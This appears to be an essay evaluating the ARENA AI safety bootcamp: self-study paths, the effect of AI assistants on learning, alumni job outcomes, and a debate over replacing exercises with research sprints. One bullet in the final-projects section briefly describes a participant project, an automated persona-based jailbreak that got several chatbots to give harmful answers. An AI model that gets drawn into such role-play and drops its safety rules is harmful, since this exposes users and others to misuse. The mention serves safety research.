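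BlueDot still has its unit based on the interpretability chapter, but its main technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, is separate. The course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, and consists of reading, writing and group discussions. It teaches what the main approaches to safety are, and BlueDot presents it as preparation for programs such as ARENA.

Study groups need even less organization. Programmers at the Recurse Center, a self-directed programming retreat, formed one in 2024. *ARENA Tech tips* (zachlipp, 2024) describes three ways for members to run the notebooks and calls Colab the simplest to set up. A member's page, *ARENA*, lists the topics and useful reading and says notes on the material may come later.

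*ARENA in 12 weeks* gives study groups a timetable, with five weeks on interpretability. Its organizers recommend groups of two or three, without a TA. Members read an explanation during the week, then meet for three to four hours and take turns typing in one shared notebook. Anyone who uses a solution should work it out again in their own words, according to *How the course works*.

That adds up to 15 to 20 hours together on interpretability, or about half to two thirds of a bootcamp week. The plan is for people who know Python but have never studied machine learning, so they will probably have to skip a lot or meet more often. One evening is very little time for a beginner to build a transformer, which Nanda guesses takes 10 to 20 hours.

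### Nanda's limit of one month

Nanda thinks people can learn mechanistic interpretability on their own, but that many spend too long preparing. In advice last updated in September 2025, he recommends three stages:

1. Spend at most a month on the basics, aiming for breadth.
2. Spend two to four weeks on small projects that take one to five days each.
3. Work in research sprints of one to two weeks. Review each one afterward and change topic unless it is going very well.

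He reasons that people get feedback on some skills faster than on others. Someone learning to write and debug an experiment finds out within minutes or hours whether it works. It can take weeks to find out whether they should have abandoned a project, and months to learn which ideas are worth pursuing. Exercises mainly give practice at the first skill. Beginners should therefore get some research experience early, even if their first projects are poor.

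ARENA is one of the main tools for the first stage, but Nanda recommends only part of it. He considers the transformer set and the first three sections of the introduction to interpretability essential. He also recommends the set on tracing circuits and thinks the one on sparse autoencoders is worthwhile, though learners can skip training an autoencoder and concentrate on using one.

Anyone following this advice should check the sets' titles as well as their numbers. Nanda lists the autoencoder set as 1.3.2, but since the 2026 reorganization 1.3.2 has covered function vectors and steering, and autoencoders are in 1.3.3.

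He suggests that learners check their progress by coding the core techniques themselves on a small model: activation patching, linear probes, using an existing autoencoder, and finding the texts that activate a component most. One of his exercises is to make a happiness vector. The learner has a language model write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, takes the difference between their average activations in a middle layer, and steers with it while another language model rates how happy the results sound. This takes little code, but there is no test function to check whether the steering has worked, so the learner has to decide how much of the vector to add and whether the text still makes sense.

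A month may be too short for people with jobs. Nanda's rough guesses add up to 35 to 100 hours for machine learning prerequisites, a transformer, the tools and an overview of the field. Someone studying ten hours a week has about 43 hours in a month, near the bottom of that range. For part-time learners, a limit in hours makes more sense than an end date.

It also helps to limit the number of notebooks. A reader of the solo guide calculated that doing one bootcamp day per week would take 20 weeks, and argued that this is a long time to put off projects. Montoya (2025), in *August Recap 2025*, describes a data scientist who combined ARENA with reproducing other people's research. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests making the notebooks a prerequisite for a program of research sprints.

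### What AI assistants change

McDougall suggests that learners complete only the exercises that seem worth the time, and now leans toward recommending AI coding assistants to speed up the work. McDougall gives four reasons to use the notebooks rather than just asking an AI agent to replicate a research paper's results: they are reliable, teach ideas in a sensible order, explain how each method fits into the field, and make learners more skeptical.

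Of the reasons to use the notebooks, reliability is probably the one that AI progress weakens most. McDougall tested them so that learners wouldn't waste time on outdated libraries or models that no longer work, but an AI assistant can now often fix such problems, including missing libraries like the ones Kaieda ran into. The notebooks still have the advantage of known results, so a beginner who gets a strange plot can compare it with the solution.

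The second reason depends on learners doing the exercises. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All were given coding tasks using a Python library they didn't know, and half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

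How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores a great deal. Those who left most of the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40%, while those who asked it conceptual questions or had it explain the code it wrote averaged 65% or more. But participants chose how to use it, so the second group may have already been more curious or more capable. The groups were also small, and the quiz came right after the task.

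An older experiment found no harm to learning. In *Studying the Effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) gave 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 45 short Python tasks. The half who could use Codex, an early AI code generator, completed 1.15 times as many tasks as the others and scored 1.8 times as high. A week later, without Codex, they did slightly better than the others, but the difference was not significant. After each task, learners had to modify code by hand, which may have kept them from relying on Codex for everything.

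The assistant's design can also affect learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, and a version that gave hints instead of answers raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while the version with hints did almost no harm. The study covered mathematics rather than programming, but it suggests that the helper in ARENA's sidebar should give a hint before a finished function.

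None of these experiments tested ARENA or interpretability. Shen and Tamkin's is the closest match, because their participants were programmers learning something new, as most of ARENA's learners are. Their experiment supports McDougall's view that guided exercises are worth keeping, but it also suggests a drawback to the faster pace he recommends. A learner who has an assistant fill in every function will pass all the tests and may learn very little. ARENA's learners could always copy the solutions, but with an assistant they might not notice that they are doing so.

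The experiments give little evidence about the third reason, the context that the notebooks provide. Language models can supply some of that context. Nanda advises learners to give a model the relevant papers and the source code of the library they are using, then explain a concept back to it and ask for criticism. To discourage flattery, he suggests presenting the explanation as someone else's. He also recommends asking models for ARENA-style coding exercises with tests and blank functions. Such exercises make a fixed set of notebooks less necessary, although a beginner can't easily tell whether a generated exercise has left out the important idea.

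McDougall's fourth reason has the most support. Exercises such as the failed steering experiment are meant to help people catch an AI agent's mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging. People who rely more on assistants while learning may therefore be less prepared to supervise them.

All this suggests that learners should decide what to delegate to an AI assistant based on what each exercise teaches. Plotting results and logging training runs are good candidates, as a reader of the solo guide suggested. Learners should probably write their first attention layer and first patching hook themselves, and predict the result before running the code. Kaieda worked through the exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asking it why an implementation was correct and using it to set up experiments beyond the notebooks. The higher-scoring participants used their assistant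 in a similar way, and working like this gives someone studying alone part of what a partner or TA would provide.

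## What alumni did next and whether exercises prepare people for research

ARENA aims to get people into technical AI safety work, so on the last day of each run it asks participants about jobs as well as skills.

### Jobs on the last day

| Run | Participants | Confirmed full-time safety positions | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 33 | 4 | not reported | 24 |
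| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 8 | not reported | 19 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 23 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 24 or 25 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

A confirmed position is one that starts within about four months. Some people in the sixth run are counted in more than one column. The report on the seventh run gives two totals for people applying or planning to apply. The lower total fits the cohort's size, since four others were in hiring processes and one had a part-time safety job and didn't want a full-time one.

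Across the five runs, 22 of 143 participants, or 15%, had a confirmed position, but many had it before they arrived. ARENA reported that this was true of all six in the eighth run and most of the eight in the fifth, who were mainly research scientists and doctoral students. At least 11 of the 22 positions therefore can't have resulted from the bootcamp. ARENA didn't report when the four people in its fourth run got their offers. Some may have started the hiring process before the bootcamp, though one reader asked how they had completed it in about a month.

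ARENA credits itself with far fewer outcomes. In the sixth run, it counted at least two hiring processes that began because of the bootcamp, and one part-time job. It counted one more hiring process in the seventh run and two in the eighth, for a total of at least five hiring processes and one part-time job among 82 participants.

These small numbers don't show that the bootcamp fails, because five weeks is a short time to find a job and many participants return to a degree. In the fifth run, most of those who already had positions came because the material would help them do their work better. The surveys don't cover how well they do that work, which is the outcome that matters for them.

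The last column is even weaker evidence of the bootcamp's effect. ARENA admits people partly for how likely they are to work on AI safety, so you would expect most of them to plan to do so. The eighth run's survey does suggest some change, since 18 of 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly, four of them significantly.

### Later careers

In *ARENA 2.0* (2023), O'Rourke and McDougall said they planned to contact participants after about six months to ask what they were doing and whether the bootcamp had helped them get there. ARENA's reports on the fourth to eighth runs give no figures on either question for earlier cohorts.

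Other programs have collected data on what their alumni did next. For example, MATS found that 61% of the participants in one of its extension programs were working full time on AI safety within five months. Such a follow-up is therefore feasible, but ARENA shouldn't be judged against that figure, because these participants had already completed MATS's main research program.

ARENA has published examples of what its alumni did next. In its call for applicants to the ninth run, it lists research programs they have joined, including MATS, and employers such as Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also says that some have started their own organizations, but gives no numbers.

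ARENA has described what every participant did next only for its first run. By late 2023, about a year after that run ended, all five full-time participants had done something that excited McDougall. Their work included interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, building a community around open-source interpretability tools, and research with Owain Evans. From the second run, OpenAI had already hired one person to work on evaluations, and another had reached the final interviews for an engineering job at DeepMind.

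Liza Tennant took part in ARENA's fifth run in spring 2025, and by that autumn she was a researcher at Google DeepMind. She has since returned to speak at three runs. But she was already a specialist in reinforcement learning and gave a guest lecture on it during her own cohort's bootcamp, so while ARENA may have helped her career, it didn't turn her from a beginner into a researcher.

A participant in the second run commented under O'Rourke and McDougall's report that there was a good chance they would take a job in capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful rather than safer. They preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had spent months with little or no funding. McDougall replied to similar worries that he would change his mind about the program's effects if later check-ins found a nontrivial fraction of alumni in capabilities work. Measuring that fraction would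 require the follow-up he and O'Rourke had planned.

Examples like these can't show how often alumni succeed, because they leave out the other alumni. About 175 people completed the first eight runs, so ten impressive careers could mean that 6% of alumni do well, or that most do and ARENA has named only a few. ARENA naturally picks alumni who make the program look good, and alumni are more likely to write about a project that worked than one they dropped.

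### Final projects

The bootcamp's last week is the closest it comes to testing whether participants can do research, because they choose a question and the notebooks no longer supply the steps. O’Rourke and McDougall wrote that the second run's projects far exceeded their expectations. They picked out four:

- A study of goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The participants looked for where this happens inside a network trained to solve mazes.
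- A study of how language models store relevant information from a long prompt and gather it across token positions.
- A search for directions that encode truth in GPT-2 XL, using methods from inference-time intervention.
- An automated attack that gets chatbots to play characters who ignore safety rules. It produced harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B across 43 categories of misuse.

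The first three are interpretability projects, and their methods are close to those in the chapter. The participants posted write-ups of the first two. This is reasonable evidence that some people can move from the exercises to a question of their own. It doesn't show that they can do it alone, because Alex Variengien, who had helped trace the IOI circuit, mentored the study of information flow, and the maze study had two mentors. The projects also continued well beyond the week, and nearly half of the participants were still working on some version of theirs when McDougall answered comments on the report.

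A year later, ARENA thought many of the fourth run's projects could be published. It planned to give more feedback, encourage write-ups and help people find collaborators. Its reports don't give the number of projects that have led to a write-up or a paper, so these examples, like the career examples, can't show how common such outcomes are.

### The case for research sprints

A former participant and TA, now a research manager at MATS, thinks most of the bootcamp should look like its last week. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests the following schedule:

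- **Week 0 (optional):** tools and working habits, such as setting up infrastructure, estimating computing needs, coding with AI, managing a project and resolving conflicts.
- **Week 1:** an interpretability project.
- **Week 2:** an evaluations project.
- **Week 3:** a project that involves fine-tuning models or building model organisms.
- **Week 4:** a topic of the participant's choice, or work on open-source software with the people who maintain it.

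Applicants would study the notebooks beforehand and take an automated test on them, perhaps 30 questions on four notebooks with a pass mark of 80%. Current researchers at programs such as MATS would each mentor a project for a week, which would also let them practice mentoring.

The main argument against the exercises as preparation for research is that new researchers lack research skills more than they lack the knowledge in the notebooks. Researchers have to design experiments, set up their own code and judge which results are worth pursuing. ARENA's exercises give little practice at this because they have right answers and come with ready-made tests.

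The second argument is that ARENA benefits the field most as a signal to other programs. As evidence, the proposal cites the many participants who have done safety research before they arrive, and at least four people who took ARBOx, the two-week version of the course, and went on to selective fellowships. If two weeks are enough for that, the other three weeks of the full course may add little.

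An alumnus who has since completed MATS largely agreed in a comment. They thought most of the really valuable parts of ARENA would fit into one week, mainly the transformer material and a few parts of the interpretability chapter. They wrote that practice at solving the set problems "has not transferred into doing better research for me to a significant extent". They valued the confidence they gained, the validation of getting in, the people they met and the exposure to LISA. They still thought attending was almost certainly much better than not attending for most people in AI safety.

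### The replies

James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, liked the idea of week-long sprints but thought they should be a separate program. He partly agreed with the central claim, in that he would expect four weeks of sprints to do more good than four weeks of exercises if every participant already knew the ARENA material. But he doubted that enough people would qualify, because people generally struggle to work through the notebooks alone.

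The evidence from self-study mostly supports him. For example, people who finished TARA thought they would have been unlikely to complete the curriculum alone. Another commenter calculated that someone who did one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. But under the proposal, applicants need to do only a few notebooks and don't have to finish them. That could plausibly be enough for the interpretability sprint, since the two core exercise sets cover most of what a first project needs, but three further topics would each need some preparation too.

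Hindmarch also argued that research programs are already common and programs that teach technical skills are relatively rare, so converting a skills program into a research program would probably gain little. But there may still be too few research programs. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. Some of the rejected applicants could presumably do a good week of research with a mentor, and a sprint program might suit them.

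Other commenters said participants would be rusty and would spend part of each week reviewing, so organizers would have to supply well-defined projects of about 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. Organizers would still need TAs, because switching topics every week creates new software problems that can take hours to fix. The more of a project organizers define in advance, the more it resembles a long exercise and the less practice participants get at choosing a research question.

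Hindmarch's main disagreement with the proposal, as both sides see it, is over whether sprints would help the people who actually come to ARENA more than exercises would. Eight of the 26 participants in the eighth run came from AI safety work or fellowships and could probably have started research immediately. A physicist who had just learned PyTorch might have spent the first sprint learning what an activation is. A program that admits both kinds of people could let them choose between sprints and exercises.

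Participants have asked for changes similar to those in the proposal, but they haven't asked ARENA to drop the notebooks. Some in the seventh run wanted a longer research sprint at the end, and several in the eighth wanted more time for projects. The eighth run also included a hackathon, and participants liked having two chances to run a self-contained project. Workflows for coding with AI agents were among their most requested new topics, and the proposal would cover them in week 0.

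But these participants also complained that the evaluations exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track, and a research sprint would give them even less. The proposal is partly meant to teach people to work without that feedback, so participants might rate a good sprint lower than a good notebook.

### Whether the practice carries over

To support their experience, the alumnus noted that research has found remarkably little transfer of learning across domains. That is a good reason to doubt that finishing hard notebooks makes someone a better researcher in general, but it is less relevant to specific skills. Someone who has written an activation patching hook and later patches a different model is doing nearly the same task, so they should find it easier even if general problem-solving ability doesn't transfer at all.

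The alumnus also knows excellent interpretability researchers who never did anything like the notebooks. Their success shows that the notebooks aren't necessary, but not whether they help. It is also hard to judge what an early course contributed, because basic knowledge soon feels obvious. A researcher who checks a patching result against the unpatched run may no longer remember learning to do so.

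The alumnus does have an advantage over ARENA's exit surveys, having tried research since. Participants say what they gained most on the last day, before they have had much chance to use it. Their answers also vary from one cohort to the next:

| Most valuable gain | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skills and knowledge | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| Connections in the field | 14 | 12 | 12 |
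| Confidence | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Career prospects | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Final project | 3 | 2 | not listed |
| People who answered | 26 | 29 | 26 |

Participants could name more than one gain. In the sixth run, connections and confidence both ranked above skills, much as the alumnus would expect. In the eighth, more than two thirds of participants mentioned skills. All three cohorts valued connections, but they could also have made these while doing research sprints in the same office.

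The alumnus thought ARENA mainly teaches the technical side of writing code, the part of research that AI agents can most easily take over. This argument may become stronger over time. It applies to many of the functions learners fill in, but less to exercises such as the failed steering experiment.

### Skill, signal and selection

The debate over signaling mixes the claim that attending ARENA changes what employers and other programs believe about someone with the claim that ARENA picks people who would have done well anyway. When Hindmarch questioned the evidence for signaling, the proposal's author replied that "signaling" might be the wrong word. Their hunch was that the four ARBOx alumni had a very good chance of getting their fellowships without ARBOx, which is a claim about selection.

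The success of four alumni doesn't settle the question, because they may have been strong candidates from the start, learned enough in two weeks, or benefited from having ARBOx on their applications. Hindmarch took their success as evidence that a structured course makes people better applicants, and it is consistent with that too. The prior research experience of many participants is also ambiguous evidence. Another commenter pointed out that someone who already has MATS on their résumé gains little by adding ARENA, so any such people who attend probably do so to learn.

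Better evidence for signaling comes from recruiters at OpenAI and Anthropic, who asked ARENA after the second run whether it was excited about any of the participants. The organizers' judgment can help good people get noticed even if they learned nothing. But that would not justify five weeks of teaching, since ARENA could interview applicants and recommend the best without a bootcamp.

People can also put the ARENA curriculum on their résumés without attending the program. SPAR, which pairs applicants with research mentors, advises technical applicants to strengthen their résumés by completing it. Anyone can do that for free, so completing it suggests knowledge and persistence rather than selection by ARENA.

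Replacing exercises with research would not remove the signaling either. MATS, whose participants do research with mentors, surveyed 123 alumni in 2025 about how the program had helped them. The most common answer was increased research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS's conclusion that alumni named skill less often than networks and credentials is true only if the other answers are added together. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

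### What selection does to the figures

Suppose that a year after a run, 50% of participants work in AI safety, compared with 10% of the applicants ARENA turned down. The gap of 40 percentage points looks like a large effect. But ARENA chose the participants for their technical ability and their interest in safety, so perhaps 40% of them would have found such jobs anyway. The gap then has two parts:

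$$50 - 10 = \underbrace{(50 - 40)}_{\text{effect of attending}} + \underbrace{(40 - 10)}_{\text{selection}}$$

In this example, selection accounts for three quarters of the gap. Nobody can observe the 40% directly, because the participants did attend. Better selection would raise that figure and improve the program's job figures even if the teaching stayed the same.

One way around this is to compare people just above and just below the admission cutoff, who should be similar in most other ways. Hindmarch wrote that ARENA has done this in an unpublished comparison and found that attending had an effect for borderline applicants, but he added that signaling could explain it. He didn't give the size of the effect or the number of people involved.

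This is the best evidence so far that ARENA does more than select good people, and publishing it would help. The result could still be quite uncertain. Suppose ARENA traced 75 people on each side of the cutoff and found that 45% of those who attended worked in safety, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would run from about 0 to 30 points. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants, who might gain more than the strongest participants because they have more to learn, or less because they can't keep up.

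### What would separate teaching from the rest

Comparing applicants on either side of the admissions cutoff measures the combined effect of the teaching, contacts, confidence and résumé line that come with attending. To isolate the effect of the teaching, ARENA would need to compare people who were taught different things but got the same other benefits.

Comparing participants with people who accepted a place but then couldn't come would partly control for selection. The fifth to eighth runs had 26 such people, though some attended a later run. They had passed the same selection as the participants and could tell employers so. If participants did much better than this group, selection would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison has flaws, because one of the 26 turned down ARENA for another job and others had personal difficulties that might also have affected their careers. It also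 wouldn't separate the effect of the teaching from that of the people participants met.

An experiment within a cohort would be more informative and test the proposal directly. Everyone could do the two core interpretability sets on Monday and Tuesday. For the rest of the week, ARENA would randomly assign half of the pairs to the usual notebooks and half to a short research sprint. Both groups would have the same office, speakers and credential, so any average difference beyond chance would come from how they spent those three days.

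At the end of the bootcamp, researchers could grade the final projects without knowing which group each participant had been in. O'Rourke and McDougall drew up suitable criteria in 2023: depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clear and replicable results, and good engineering. Because final projects vary in difficulty, graders could also give every participant the same flawed experiment and ask what was wrong with it.

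One cohort would be too small for a clear answer. With 13 pairs and a standard deviation of 2 points on a 10-point scale, the groups would have to differ by more than 2 points before ARENA could rule out chance. Combining four cohorts would reduce the required difference to about 1 point, but running them would take roughly a year and a half at ARENA's recent pace.
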